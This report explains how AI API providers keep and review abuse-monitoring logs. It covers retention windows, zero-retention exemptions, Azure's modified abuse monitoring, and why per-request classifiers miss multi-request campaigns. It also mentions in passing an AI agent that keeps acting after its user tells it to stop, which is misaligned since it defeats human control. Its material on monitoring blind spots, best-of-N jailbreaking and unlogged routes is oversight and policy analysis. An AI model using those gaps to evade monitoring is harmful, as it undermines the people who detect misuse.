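# Thirty-day abuse-monitoring logs at AI API providers and what they can detect

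## What abuse-monitoring logs are and why providers keep them

An abuse-monitoring log is a record of prompts, outputs and related data that an AI company stores so that it can find and investigate breaches of its usage rules. Companies that sell access to language models usually keep each prompt or output for a limited time after it arrives, often thirty days, and then delete it. This period is called the retention window. The company's investigators can review what a customer sent until the window ends, but after that they have little more than what automated checks flagged when the request was processed.

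### Who the provider can see

An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software use another's over the internet. A firm that wants a language model in its product usually uses the API of the model's owner, called the provider. The firm's servers send the provider a message containing the name of a model, the text for it to work on and a secret key that identifies the firm's account. The provider runs the model and sends back the output.

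OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, lists Snap as an early customer that had built Snapchat's My AI chatbot on the new service. Someone who types a question into My AI is an end user, who has an account with Snap, the business customer, but not necessarily with OpenAI, the provider. OpenAI receives the question as part of Snap's traffic, mixed with questions from the chatbot's other users. Unless Snap adds information to the requests that distinguishes these users, all the requests appear to OpenAI to come from a single customer.

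Snap could add a safety identifier, a string that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to create it by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it the same way every time without revealing the original. OpenAI can then tell users apart without learning who they are. It recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and they do not carry over between APIs or sessions, so the customer has to pass the same value each time. Vercel runs a gateway through which developers reach several providers, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to send identifiers through the gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

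Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious traffic comes from an organisation that sends no user identifiers, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access for the entire organisation. If the organisation does send identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. The block's effectiveness still depends on the customer's sign-up process, so OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

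### The path of one request

When an end user's question arrives at OpenAI, it first goes through an inline classifier, an automated check that scores a request or response during processing and needs no stored history. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The score can delay the answer. Under the checks introduced with GPT-5, if a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI may delay a streamed response (one that appears piece by piece as the model produces it) while it runs additional checks. The text starts to appear only if the response passes.

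Ordinarily, the provider returns the response to the customer and puts a copy in the abuse-monitoring log. According to OpenAI's API data documentation (copy dated 6 November 2026), the log may contain the prompt, the response and metadata derived from them, such as the classifier's output. OpenAI describes this logging as the default for all API use, but its list of functions shows no abuse-monitoring retention for audio transcription, audio translation or its moderation tool.

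Automated analysis can continue after the user has received the answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. The list covers all of OpenAI's services and does not separate tools that run while a request is being processed from those that run on stored data. A flag is a mark that one of these systems, or a human reviewer, puts on content that may break the rules.

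OpenAI sorts GPT-5 requests by level of risk. A single flag may have no consequences, but an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If these requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

Humans review only a small part of the traffic, and only late in the process. Under OpenAI's March 2023 policy, only authorised employees and specialised contractors could read API data, and only to investigate and verify suspected abuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out a stricter procedure in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It applies to customers who previously had no data retention and now want the company's most capable models. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read these customers' stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can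 open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and each opening is recorded in a separate access log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress.

A provider deletes old entries continuously, so the log is a rolling window in which the oldest day drops out as each new day comes in. With a thirty-day window, a prompt sent on 1 June is gone by 1 July, and an investigator who opens the log on 15 July finds nothing from before 15 June.

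Some records stay longer because of a hold, a decision or legal duty to keep particular records past their normal deletion date. A hold can preserve only records that the provider has not yet deleted. OpenAI allows itself to keep records longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes similar exceptions for safety investigations and legal requirements. A hold can be broad. During its litigation with The New York Times, OpenAI was for some months under a court order to retain consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, that duty ended on 26 September 2025, but the company continued to store a limited set of April–September 2025 user data.

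### Application state and training data

Providers can also store prompts as application state, which is data kept so that a product feature works, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. OpenAI keeps saved conversations until the customer deletes them. Its Responses API, one of the main ways to get text from its models, by default stores each response as application state for at least thirty days, while the abuse-monitoring log holds a separate copy for up to thirty days. The customer can prevent the application-state copy by changing a setting in the request, but needs OpenAI's approval to keep content out of the log.

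OpenAI offers that approval in two forms. Modified abuse monitoring, a name Microsoft also uses for its Azure version, keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and leaves the product's storage features working. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps that content out of the logs, but it turns off the storage of responses as application state. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes ZDR as a promise not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request.

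Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions, though. OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material and keeps flagged images for manual review, regardless of the customer's retention arrangement. Some features need storage to work, and OpenAI warns that these, including saved conversations and uploaded files, may still hold application state in a ZDR account. If a business with ZDR uploads documents for a model to search, those documents may therefore remain on OpenAI's servers.

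Thirty-day logs are not, by default, training data, which is text that a company uses to build or improve a model. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only when the customer opts in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

### Judging one request and judging many

An inline classifier checks only one exchange at a time. That is enough to detect a good deal of abuse, since a request for working ransomware is suspicious regardless of who sends it or what they sent before. Abuse is harder to detect when each request looks unremarkable on its own.

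In August 2026, Aleah Houze, head of product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters an example of possible misuse that spans conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access, or about what security tools can detect, in another. Each question looks like ordinary research when read separately, but together they may reveal an attempted cyber attack, she said, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

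A classifier given only one of the questions can't reliably distinguish an attacker from people who defend networks for a living, because they ask both questions too. A check strict enough to stop either question would also stop many of these defenders, and a check loose enough to let them work would let the attacker through. The suspicion comes from the combination, and to notice it, a system needs a record of the first question when the second arrives. It also needs a reason to connect the two, such as a shared account or safety identifier, so whom the provider can see matters here as well.

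A campaign is a series of requests that serves one harmful purpose, possibly over several sessions or accounts. Houze's example was an illustration, not a case that OpenAI had investigated, but the companies name other kinds of campaign. Anthropic points to best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a one per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeded would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The safeguards would stop nearly all of these prompts, and each would look merely odd on its own, but hardly any innocent user would send 300 near-copies of the same prompt.

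Stolen credentials are a different problem because the attacker is using a genuine customer's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved the theft or misappropriation of business customers' credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. To recognise abnormal behaviour, the provider needs some record of that customer's usual traffic. OpenAI adds a case with no human attacker, in which an AI agent working through a long task continues to act after its user has told it to stop.

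Instead of storing text, a provider could keep a count of suspicious requests, but a count would miss some attacks. Each time the inline classifier scored a request as suspicious, the provider would add one to the account's count and could discard the prompt. OpenAI applies thresholds of suspicious cyber activity to ZDR customers too, and also blocks individual requests for them. Counting probably works quite well against best-of-N jailbreaking, because the classifier should flag many of the attempts. It doesn't catch Houze's attacker, whose two questions each score as harmless and leave the count at zero. To catch that attacker, a system has to compare the content of different requests.

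In their announcements, Anthropic and OpenAI don't give a count of the cases they caught only by looking at exchanges together, and both have products to sell. Still, they agree that checking each exchange separately misses some abuse. Anthropic has used this to justify compulsory retention for its most capable models, which it says carries some commercial risk, while OpenAI has used it to explain a system meant to make such retention unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledged the problem even though it had good reason to tell its customers that separate checks were enough.

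### Where the thirty days came from

On 1 March 2023, OpenAI set a 30-day limit on how long it would retain, for abuse and misuse monitoring, data sent through its API. It would then delete the data unless the law required otherwise (*API data usage policies*, 2023). In the same update, OpenAI stopped using customers' API data for training by default.

OpenAI presented the limit as a concession to customers. Its announcement listed the thirty-day default among the changes it had made after six months of feedback. *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a news report from the same day, treated the new terms as a response to complaints from developers and users. In a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "open to less on a case-by-case basis". The policy already let business customers ask for no storage at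 all if their uses carried a low risk of misuse.

On the same day, OpenAI stopped requiring pre-launch review of customers' applications, crediting improvements in its automated monitoring. The change presumably made the company rely more on monitoring traffic after launch, at about the time it was limiting how much past traffic it stored.

No provider appears to have published a reason for choosing thirty days. OpenAI explained why it keeps the data, but not why it keeps it for thirty days rather than ten or ninety. Anthropic argues that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time" and refers readers to a technical white paper for the threat model behind its policy, but its public articles do not explain why that period should be thirty days. OpenAI introduced thirty days as a maximum in 2023, while in a 24 November 2026 copy of Anthropic's terms for its most capable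 models, it is the minimum.

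## How long each provider keeps prompts and outputs

Thirty days is the most common retention period among the large API providers, though several use a different period or give no figure. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to thirty days, according to a copy of its documentation dated 23 November 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, stores all API requests and responses for thirty days, according to *Security*, a customer FAQ last updated on 10 October 2026 under the company's newer name, SpaceXSI. Cohere deletes logged prompts and outputs after thirty days (December 2025). Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives thirty "rolling" days for abuse monitoring, but it excludes personal data that customers process for business, so a company's contract may differ. Anthropic keeps ordinary API traffic for at most thirty days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*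 (copy dated 8 June 2026).

Google has two services for developers, with different retention rules. On the Gemini API, it keeps prompts, any context sent with them and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page, last updated on 28 April 2026. Willison, in *Preview*, quotes the email in which Google told customers that it would start logging paid traffic on 13 December 2024 and that such logging was standard practice across the industry. Google also has a guide to keeping no data, *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* (May 2026).

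Google's other service is Vertex AI, a cloud product now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. For most models there, Google logs prompts only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. It may keep those prompts for up to 90 days (copy dated 25 August 2026). In September 2025, the limit was 30 days.

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models, many of them from other companies. It stores no prompts or outputs for most of these models, but it now does for the newest. In a version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* dated 3 June 2026, AWS ruled out both storage and human review. Six days later, Anthropic introduced its first Covered Models, for which retention is compulsory. By 4 November, according to a revised version on AWS's European documentation site, AWS was storing all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, as well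 as flagged traffic to OpenAI's models, except four in the gpt-oss family. It keeps both for up to thirty days.

In September 2024, Microsoft stated online that Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models, stored all prompts and outputs for up to thirty days. It later removed the statement. When Simon (2025) asked about it on Microsoft's support forum, in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee replied that the period still applied. Microsoft's privacy terms (copy dated 1 May 2026) give no retention period and describe the storage of samples after automated systems detect signs of abuse. Thirty days is likely for Azure but not certain, because a forum answer carries less weight than a published term.

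There isn't even a likely figure for how long DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, keeps API traffic. Under a July 2024 version of its privacy policy, DeepSeek kept users' inputs for as long as they had an account and stored them in China. A year later, DeepSeek excluded from the policy the end users of apps that other developers build on its API, so the account-long period can't simply be applied to API traffic.

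### The terms side by side

| Provider and date of terms | Default period | What it stores | Who may read it | Stated exceptions | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 23 Nov 2026 | Up to 30 days | All traffic on most endpoints | Authorised employees and contractors (2023 policy) | Legal duty; preventing harm to OpenAI's services or third parties | Modified abuse monitoring or ZDR, by approval |
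| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI), 1 May 2026 | No figure; 30 days according to an employee in 2025 | Samples, after signs of abuse | Authorised Microsoft employees | Preview features may follow other rules | Modified abuse monitoring, by approval |
| Anthropic, ordinary models, 8 June 2026 | Within 30 days | All traffic | Not specified | Legal duty; enforcing usage rules; storage the customer controls | ZDR, by agreement |
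| Anthropic, Covered Models, 24 Nov 2026 | At least 30 days | All traffic | Automated systems by default; approved reviewers in some cases | Legal duty; safety investigations | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers |
| Google, Gemini API, 28 Apr 2026 | 55 days | All traffic | Authorised Google employees, if flagged | None stated | ZDR guide available; conditions unconfirmed |
| Google, Vertex AI, most models, 25 Aug 2026 | Up to 90 days | Suspicious prompts | Authorised Google employees | None stated | By request; automatic under some contracts |
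| Google, Vertex AI, "Advanced AI" models, 25 Aug 2026 | Up to 30 days | All traffic | Authorised Google employees, if flagged | None stated | Not always possible |
| AWS (Bedrock), most models, 4 Nov 2026 | None | Nothing | Nobody | Images of apparent child sexual abuse | Not needed |
| AWS (Bedrock), OpenAI models, 4 Nov 2026 | Up to 30 days | Flagged traffic | Automated systems; no human review stated | As above | ZDR, by request |
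| AWS (Bedrock), Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, 4 Nov 2026 | Up to 30 days | All traffic | AWS, if flagged | As above | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers |
| Mistral AI, 28 Nov 2025 | 30 rolling days | All traffic on most endpoints | Authorised team members | Legal duty or proceedings; some endpoints | ZDR, by approval |
| SpaceXSI (xAI), 10 Oct 2026 | 30 days | All traffic | Not specified | None stated | ZDR, self-service where available |
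| Cohere, 5 Dec 2025 | 30 days | All traffic | Authorised employees and service providers | Legal duty; customer contract; flagged use | ZDR, by approval |
| DeepSeek, July 2024 | Life of the account; API period unconfirmed | Inputs, at least | Unconfirmed | Handling of violations | Unconfirmed |

A provider that keeps logs for longer can still have less evidence if it stores only flagged traffic. With xAI's default settings, both of the harmless-looking questions from Houze's attacker would stay in the log for thirty days. On Vertex AI, the log for an ordinary model would include a question only if a classifier flagged it, so the 90-day limit wouldn't matter for unflagged questions. Google also describes the ordinary Vertex log as containing prompts, whereas its log for Advanced AI models contains responses too. Without the responses, an investigator can see what the customer asked for but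 not whether the model helped.

Providers also differ in why they let staff read the logs. Cohere gives authorised employees and service providers access for safety monitoring, engineering support and legal compliance. Google lets only authorised employees review Gemini API logs, through an internal review system. It uses the logged data only to enforce its policies, which includes training the models it uses for enforcement.

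For someone planning abuse, an exemption from logging may matter more than the length of the window. At SpaceXSI, a customer's team administrator can turn on zero data retention in the account settings, if the company offers them that option, after deleting any stored files and accepting the enterprise terms. Other providers review requests. Mistral AI asks customers for a legitimate reason and may refuse, according to its *Zero data retention* (copy dated 21 November 2026). Cohere requires additional commitments about how the customer will use its models, because it can't monitor for abuse in the same way without logs. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme. Google exempts Vertex AI customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement by default.

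OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption, whether zero data retention (ZDR) or modified abuse monitoring, for particular models after notifying the customer in writing.

### Ceilings and floors

OpenAI keeps a prompt for "up to" thirty days, and Anthropic deletes it "within" thirty days if the customer used an ordinary Claude model. Both periods are maximums, so a prompt sent on 1 June should be gone by 1 July, but either company could delete it on 2 June without breaking its terms.

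If the customer sends the prompt to Claude Fable 5, a Covered Model, Anthropic keeps it for "at least" thirty days, so it should still be there on 30 June. Anthropic then deletes it automatically, but gives no deadline for doing so. All other Claude models stay on the customer's existing terms, so the same customer can have a minimum retention period for Fable 5 and a maximum for other Claude models.

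A hospital that worries about leaks wants a maximum retention period, because it limits how long patients' details can stay on someone else's servers, while an investigator wants a minimum. If an investigator learns on 25 June that someone used a prompt on 1 June to plan an attack, Anthropic's rule for Covered Models guarantees that the prompt will still exist, but OpenAI's rule only makes that likely. SpaceXSI sets both a minimum and a maximum by stating that it stores traffic for thirty days and then deletes it.

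OpenAI probably keeps most entries for close to the full 30 days, since its own investigators would gain little from a log that it emptied early. The table of endpoints in its documentation lists "30 days", but the text above the table says "up to" 30 days, so customers and outside investigators have no guarantee that OpenAI will keep a particular prompt that long.

These limits also have exceptions. OpenAI can keep a log for longer when it judges that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to prevent harm. Anthropic can retain ordinary API traffic for longer to enforce its usage policy, and keeps some flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. Cohere also makes an exception for flagged use. The thirty-day limit therefore applies most reliably to traffic that nobody suspects of abuse, which includes any abuse that the classifiers missed.

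### Different periods within one provider

A provider's headline figure may not cover every part of its service. An API is divided into endpoints, separate addresses for separate functions, such as generating text or transcribing speech. OpenAI lists 28 endpoints in its data documentation, with a period for the abuse-monitoring log and another for application state. The log period is thirty days for 22 of them. A selection shows the range:

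| Function | Abuse-monitoring log | Application state | Works with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation (Responses, Chat Completions) | 30 days | None, with exceptions | Yes, with limits |
| Embeddings, speech generation | 30 days | None | Yes |
| Files, batches, fine-tuning | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Transcription, audio translation, moderation | None | None | Yes |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |

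OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log for three endpoints. They include transcription, which turns recordings into text, and moderation, which checks whether text or images are harmful. An investigator therefore can't use the thirty-day log to see what a customer transcribed last week or what the customer sent for moderation, including the worst material its users wrote.

Saved conversations can last for years if the customer never deletes them. An abuser can presumably delete a conversation at any time, but the request that produced each answer also goes through a text-generation endpoint and should leave its own entry in the thirty-day log.

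OpenAI removes objects created with the Assistants API, its older tool for building chatbots, from its servers thirty days after the customer deletes them, and keeps them indefinitely if the customer never does. Before OpenAI closed its Videos API on 24 September 2026, the documented terms gave customers 48 hours to download a generated video. OpenAI then kept the video for thirty days for abuse monitoring, so it could stay on OpenAI's servers for about 32 days in total.

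OpenAI stores some data for much less time. In background mode, the customer's software can do other work while the model generates a response, and OpenAI stores the response for roughly ten minutes so that the software can collect it. OpenAI keeps audio outputs for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue. It may also keep encrypted key/value tensors, which are numbers the model computed while processing a prompt, for up to 24 hours. Reusing these tensors avoids processing the same text again, but they are a poor substitute for a readable log.

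Mistral AI keeps traffic to its Agents API until the customer closes the account, and keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it or the account ends. Mistral says its zero data retention (ZDR) covers only endpoints that can work without storing anything, and excludes experimental and preview models.

A provider may also keep data for thirty days for reasons unrelated to abuse. If a customer lets a Gemini model consult Google Maps, Google stores the prompts and outputs for thirty days and offers no way to turn this off, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* (copy dated 29 November 2026). Google's terms limit the use of this data to reliability engineering, such as finding the cause of a fault, so they don't allow its abuse investigators to use it.

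### The same model from a different seller

A company can buy access to a Claude or OpenAI model from the model's developer or from a cloud provider it already has a contract with. If the cloud provider runs the model on its own computers, it receives the prompts, and its log and reviewers may replace the developer's.

AWS copies the model developer's software into accounts that AWS controls. Developers can't access those accounts, so they can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs, according to an April 2026 version of AWS's guide. Cohere's terms similarly say that it receives no prompts or outputs when customers use its models through another company's cloud. Its thirty-day log therefore contains no record of them.

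Providers log different amounts of traffic for OpenAI's models. OpenAI normally logs prompts sent to it directly, even if they aren't flagged. On Bedrock, AWS retains only traffic that a classifier has flagged. Google Cloud logs prompts, uploaded files and responses for OpenAI's flagship models by default and stores them in the United States for up to thirty days. On Azure, Microsoft may store a sample of the content if its systems detect signs of abuse, but it doesn't make that content available to OpenAI.

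An exemption on one platform doesn't automatically apply on another. Google doesn't recognise OpenAI's approval for ZDR on the direct API, so a company that has it must apply again on Google Cloud. Changing the setting that stops OpenAI from storing a response as application state doesn't turn on ZDR there either. The customer gives its project details to its Google account team, which passes the request to OpenAI to decide, even though Google owns the log. If OpenAI approves, Google changes the configuration, and the change reaches all its servers within 24 hours.

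Anthropic says its thirty-day minimum retention period for Covered Models applies on every platform that offers them, including Bedrock and Google Cloud. But AWS and Google both say that they keep Claude Fable 5 traffic for "up to" thirty days. Read literally, these terms are compatible only if AWS and Google delete each prompt at exactly thirty days. The companies may well mean that, but a customer comparing the contracts would have to ask them to confirm it.

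Who can review the traffic still depends on the cloud provider. AWS stores and processes Fable 5 traffic itself and doesn't share it with Anthropic. On Google Cloud, under the August 2026 terms, customers had to let Google share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring before they could use the model. AWS's documents don't fully agree on which requests its staff may review. *Data retention*, in a copy dated 23 October 2026, allows them to review any Fable 5 request, while the abuse-detection terms from 4 November mention human review only for flagged traffic.

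Bedrock enforces these choices through a setting with several levels. At the lowest level AWS stores nothing, and at a higher one the customer permits human review by AWS. If a customer chooses no storage and then calls Fable 5, AWS rejects the request with an error. If the customer permits review and calls Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model that doesn't require retention, AWS still stores nothing. A project that uses both models can therefore have a complete log for Fable 5 and no log for Opus 4.8.

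Microsoft's Foundry platform also splits responsibility this way. It offers both OpenAI and Claude models, but Anthropic runs the Claude models on infrastructure it manages. Microsoft's terms for Azure OpenAI don't apply to the Claude models, so a customer who checks only those terms could be wrong about who reviews their prompts and outputs.

This arrangement makes some investigations harder. If an attacker uses both OpenAI's API and an OpenAI model on Bedrock, OpenAI and AWS each hold part of the evidence, and AWS doesn't give OpenAI the stored prompts and outputs. In June 2026, AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with developers, which could alert OpenAI to a pattern without revealing the text. Someone would still have to work out that the two accounts belonged to the same attacker.

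### Evidence that providers delete the data

The periods in the table are promises by the providers, and outsiders can check the wording of these promises more easily than whether the providers keep them. *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024), an entry by Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, dates the start of Mistral's thirty-day retention to 22 May 2024. The entry records a change in Mistral's developer terms but does not test whether Mistral deletes prompts after 30 days.

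Several providers let customers check their retention settings. SpaceXSI adds a line to every API response showing whether zero data retention is active, and Google displays a banner in its console for approved OpenAI projects. These checks can reveal mistakes such as an approval that never took effect or a team using the wrong account. But the provider generates these signals, so customers can't use them to verify what remains on its disks.

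A customer can't confirm deletion by trying to retrieve an old response. AWS warns that, with some models, data may be kept for safety review even when the customer has turned off response storage. The customer can't retrieve that copy, so a request for the response can fail while the copy still exists.

SpaceXSI and Cohere both cite SOC 2 Type 2 audits, in which an independent accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit can include deletion, depending on its scope. Cohere provides its report on request, and SpaceXSI shares details with customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. These audits are better evidence than the terms alone, but the public can't see whether the auditors tested the thirty-day logs or what they found. No provider in the table appears to have published an outside test that searched for expired prompts and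 confirmed they were gone.

In July 2026, an outside test of Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, found that it had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes its task needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, responded that the company would delete all user data uploaded up to that point. A tester can measure an upload because the data leaves the tester's own computer, but could not use the same test to confirm a deletion on the company's servers.

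## Azure OpenAI's abuse monitoring and the option to turn it off

Microsoft monitors Azure OpenAI in stages, from automatically checking each request to suspending the customer, and lets some customers opt out of part of the process. It calls this option modified abuse monitoring, or sometimes turning abuse monitoring off. The second name is misleading because automated checks can continue and the customer can still lose access. The option only stops Microsoft from storing prompts and outputs for review and its employees from reading them.

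### From the first check to suspension

Microsoft first runs classifiers on prompts and outputs to detect harmful text and images and assign them a category and severity level. It then scores each customer's combined results for signs of abuse, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts are likely to produce a high score because they suggest intent more strongly than a single attempt does. Microsoft does not state the score thresholds or the period the scores cover.

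If the classifiers flag content, or if it seems to belong to a pattern of abuse, Microsoft may take a sample for review. By default, an automated system such as a language model reviews the sample and confirms or rejects what the earlier systems found. If the result is too uncertain in a complex case, or if automated review isn't available, an employee may read the content and confirm or correct the earlier judgement, following set guidelines.

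Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer. The customer can usually explain what happened or fix the problem, for example by blocking the user responsible. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

Customers don't always understand why they have lost access. Le (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry*, described running a small batch of requests, getting a warning about suspicious activity and still being unable to deploy any model days later. A Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked Le's resource (the instance of the service that a customer sets up) and that changing settings wouldn't unblock it. Le could appeal by identifying the resource and explaining how it was used. The moderator listed repeated requests and frequent calls among the possible causes, so the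 timing and volume of requests may matter as well as their content. The moderator didn't say what had caused Le's block or whether anyone had read the prompts.

### What Microsoft stores and who can read it

Microsoft keeps the prompts and outputs that its reviewers may need in a separate data store in each Azure geography, an area that can contain several data-centre regions. It separates the data by customer resource. If a customer lets Azure process requests anywhere in the world, the stored copy still remains in the geography the customer chose.

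Customers can't open this store themselves. De Ieso (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, asked whether the prompts and outputs were stored in the customer's tenant, the part of Azure that the customer controls. A Microsoft moderator answered that they were stored in Microsoft's environment.

Microsoft's reviewers retrieve requests by ID number. They must use secured workstations and get a team manager's approval when they need access. If the customer's model runs in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. These controls make it hard for an employee to browse a customer's traffic out of curiosity. They probably also make it hard to find a harmful request that no system has flagged, because the reviewer needs an ID to look it up.

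Microsoft used to call the third stage of abuse monitoring "Human Review and Decision" and described employees, not language models, assessing flagged content. It added automated review to its privacy terms on 18 November 2024. In October 2025, it extended those terms from Azure OpenAI to all the models it classes as Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's.

Reviewers can now read content that forms part of a potentially abusive pattern, as well as content that the monitoring system has flagged. The 2024 text, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, let them read only flagged content. The change could help catch an attacker like the one in Houze's example, whose individual questions look harmless, as long as something else about the account reveals the pattern.

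It is less clear how much content is available to read, because the current terms mention only samples, while earlier terms mentioned all prompts and outputs. *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, also says that samples are captured after a flag. But the Microsoft employee who answered Simon in the same month didn't limit the thirty-day period to samples.

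Microsoft's published terms don't make clear whether it still stores everything for a while and samples from it for review, or begins storing content only after a flag. Reviewers' access to whole patterns fits the first reading, since Microsoft often can't recognise a pattern until after the first requests have arrived. If storage begins only after a flag, the earliest requests in a campaign could be missing even from the default log.

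### Content filters, storage and human review

Modified abuse monitoring turns off the storage of content for review and the reading of it by employees, but the filter that blocks harmful content stays on. Customers who ask Microsoft to turn off "monitoring" may mean any of these three things.

The content filter, which Microsoft now calls Guardrails, is an inline classifier that blocks content above the severity level set for each category of harm. In a comment under Agustinmantaras's post, a user called Techino shared the results for a blocked prompt, which the filter had rated medium for violence and safe for hate, sexual content and self-harm, with no jailbreak attempt detected.

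Any customer can change the severity levels at which the filter blocks content. To turn the filter partly or fully off, a customer has to apply to Microsoft on a different form from the one for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves both applications, harmful answers could get through without Microsoft storing a copy of them.

| Part of the process | Default | With modified abuse monitoring |
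|---|---|---|
| Real-time content filter | On | On, unless Microsoft separately approves a change |
| Automated review for abuse | On | May continue |
| Storage of prompts and outputs for human review | On | Off |
| Human review | When needed | Off |
| Email notice, suspension | Possible | Possible |
| Saved conversations and uploaded files | Kept if the customer uses these features | No change |

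Under the exemption, automated review can examine a prompt or output only when it is sent or generated. Agustinmantaras says these checks run in memory and Azure then discards the text. Microsoft says the review can still reveal "recurring" abuse and lead to limits on the customer's access. That presumably requires Microsoft to keep some record of earlier requests, such as a count of flags, but its terms don't describe one.

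The exemption also doesn't affect data that Azure stores for product features. For example, a conversation saved with the Assistants API stays in Azure until the customer deletes it. A company that wants nothing stored therefore has to get the exemption and avoid these features.

People answering questions on Microsoft's support forum disagree about what is available. Lesson (2026) asked *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* on behalf of a platform that handles property appraisals containing names and financial details. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure had no public zero-retention plan and no setting to shorten the retention period, but didn't mention modified abuse monitoring. Two days later, a volunteer said modified abuse monitoring was the only route and listed the storage features to avoid. The volunteer's answer fits Microsoft's documentation better, although calling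 the result "zero data retention" overstates it, because those features can still store data.

### Applying for the exemption

Only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply for the exemption. Microsoft offers it to customers who handle highly sensitive data, and to those who don't want Microsoft employees to read their prompts or have no right to allow it. A hospital, for example, might not be allowed to show patients' records to Microsoft's staff.

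The conditions seem to have been narrower in 2024. Microsoft then described the exemption as one for sensitive or legally regulated data where harmful outputs or misuse were unlikely, and applicants had to attest to specific uses. Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* also mentioned use-case restrictions. The current description omits the condition that misuse be unlikely but still refers to additional requirements, so the application form may include a question about this.

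Applicants appear to give assurances more than evidence. According to a reply on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, the organisation confirms on the form that it has suitable systems for responsible use. In the reply, this is taken to include content moderation, access controls, staff training, a plan for responding to incidents and detailed logs of prompts and outputs. The applicant also ticks a box to accept the risks of turning monitoring off. The reply doesn't mention any inspection of these systems by Microsoft.

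The same reply says that opting out stops both automated and human review, but under Microsoft's terms, automated review may continue. A company that believed the reply might be surprised by an email about abuse or a suspension.

Microsoft promised one applicant a review within about ten business days, according to its acknowledgement, which the applicant quoted in June 2025 when asking what had happened to the application (坂井, 2025, *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*). If Microsoft approves, the exemption covers every Azure OpenAI resource in the subscription, the unit that groups and bills a customer's Azure services. Another reply on Microsoft Q&A confirms that a customer can't limit it to particular resources. A bank that runs a fraud-analysis tool and a public chatbot in the same subscription would lose the stored content for both. It could presumably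 avoid this by moving the chatbot to a different subscription.

The customer can check whether abuse-monitoring storage is off by opening the resource's overview page in the Azure portal, selecting "JSON View" and looking for a property called ContentLogging with the value "false". A command-line query shows the same information. The property appears only when storage is off, so a customer who can't find it shouldn't assume the exemption is active.

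Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring, but doesn't name the models or list the criteria. The warning appears in an April 2026 copy of its abuse-monitoring terms but not in the mid-2025 version. For generative AI services in preview, which Microsoft releases for testing before general availability, it reserves the right to store prompts and outputs to monitor for abuse. Its employees may review data flagged by an automated system, unless the documentation or terms for that preview rule this out. A customer with the exemption would still need to check those terms before sending confidential data to a preview model.

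### Why detection may be less accurate

Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" when it modifies abuse monitoring and nobody reviews the content. It gives no figures, but its process suggests several reasons why accuracy could drop.

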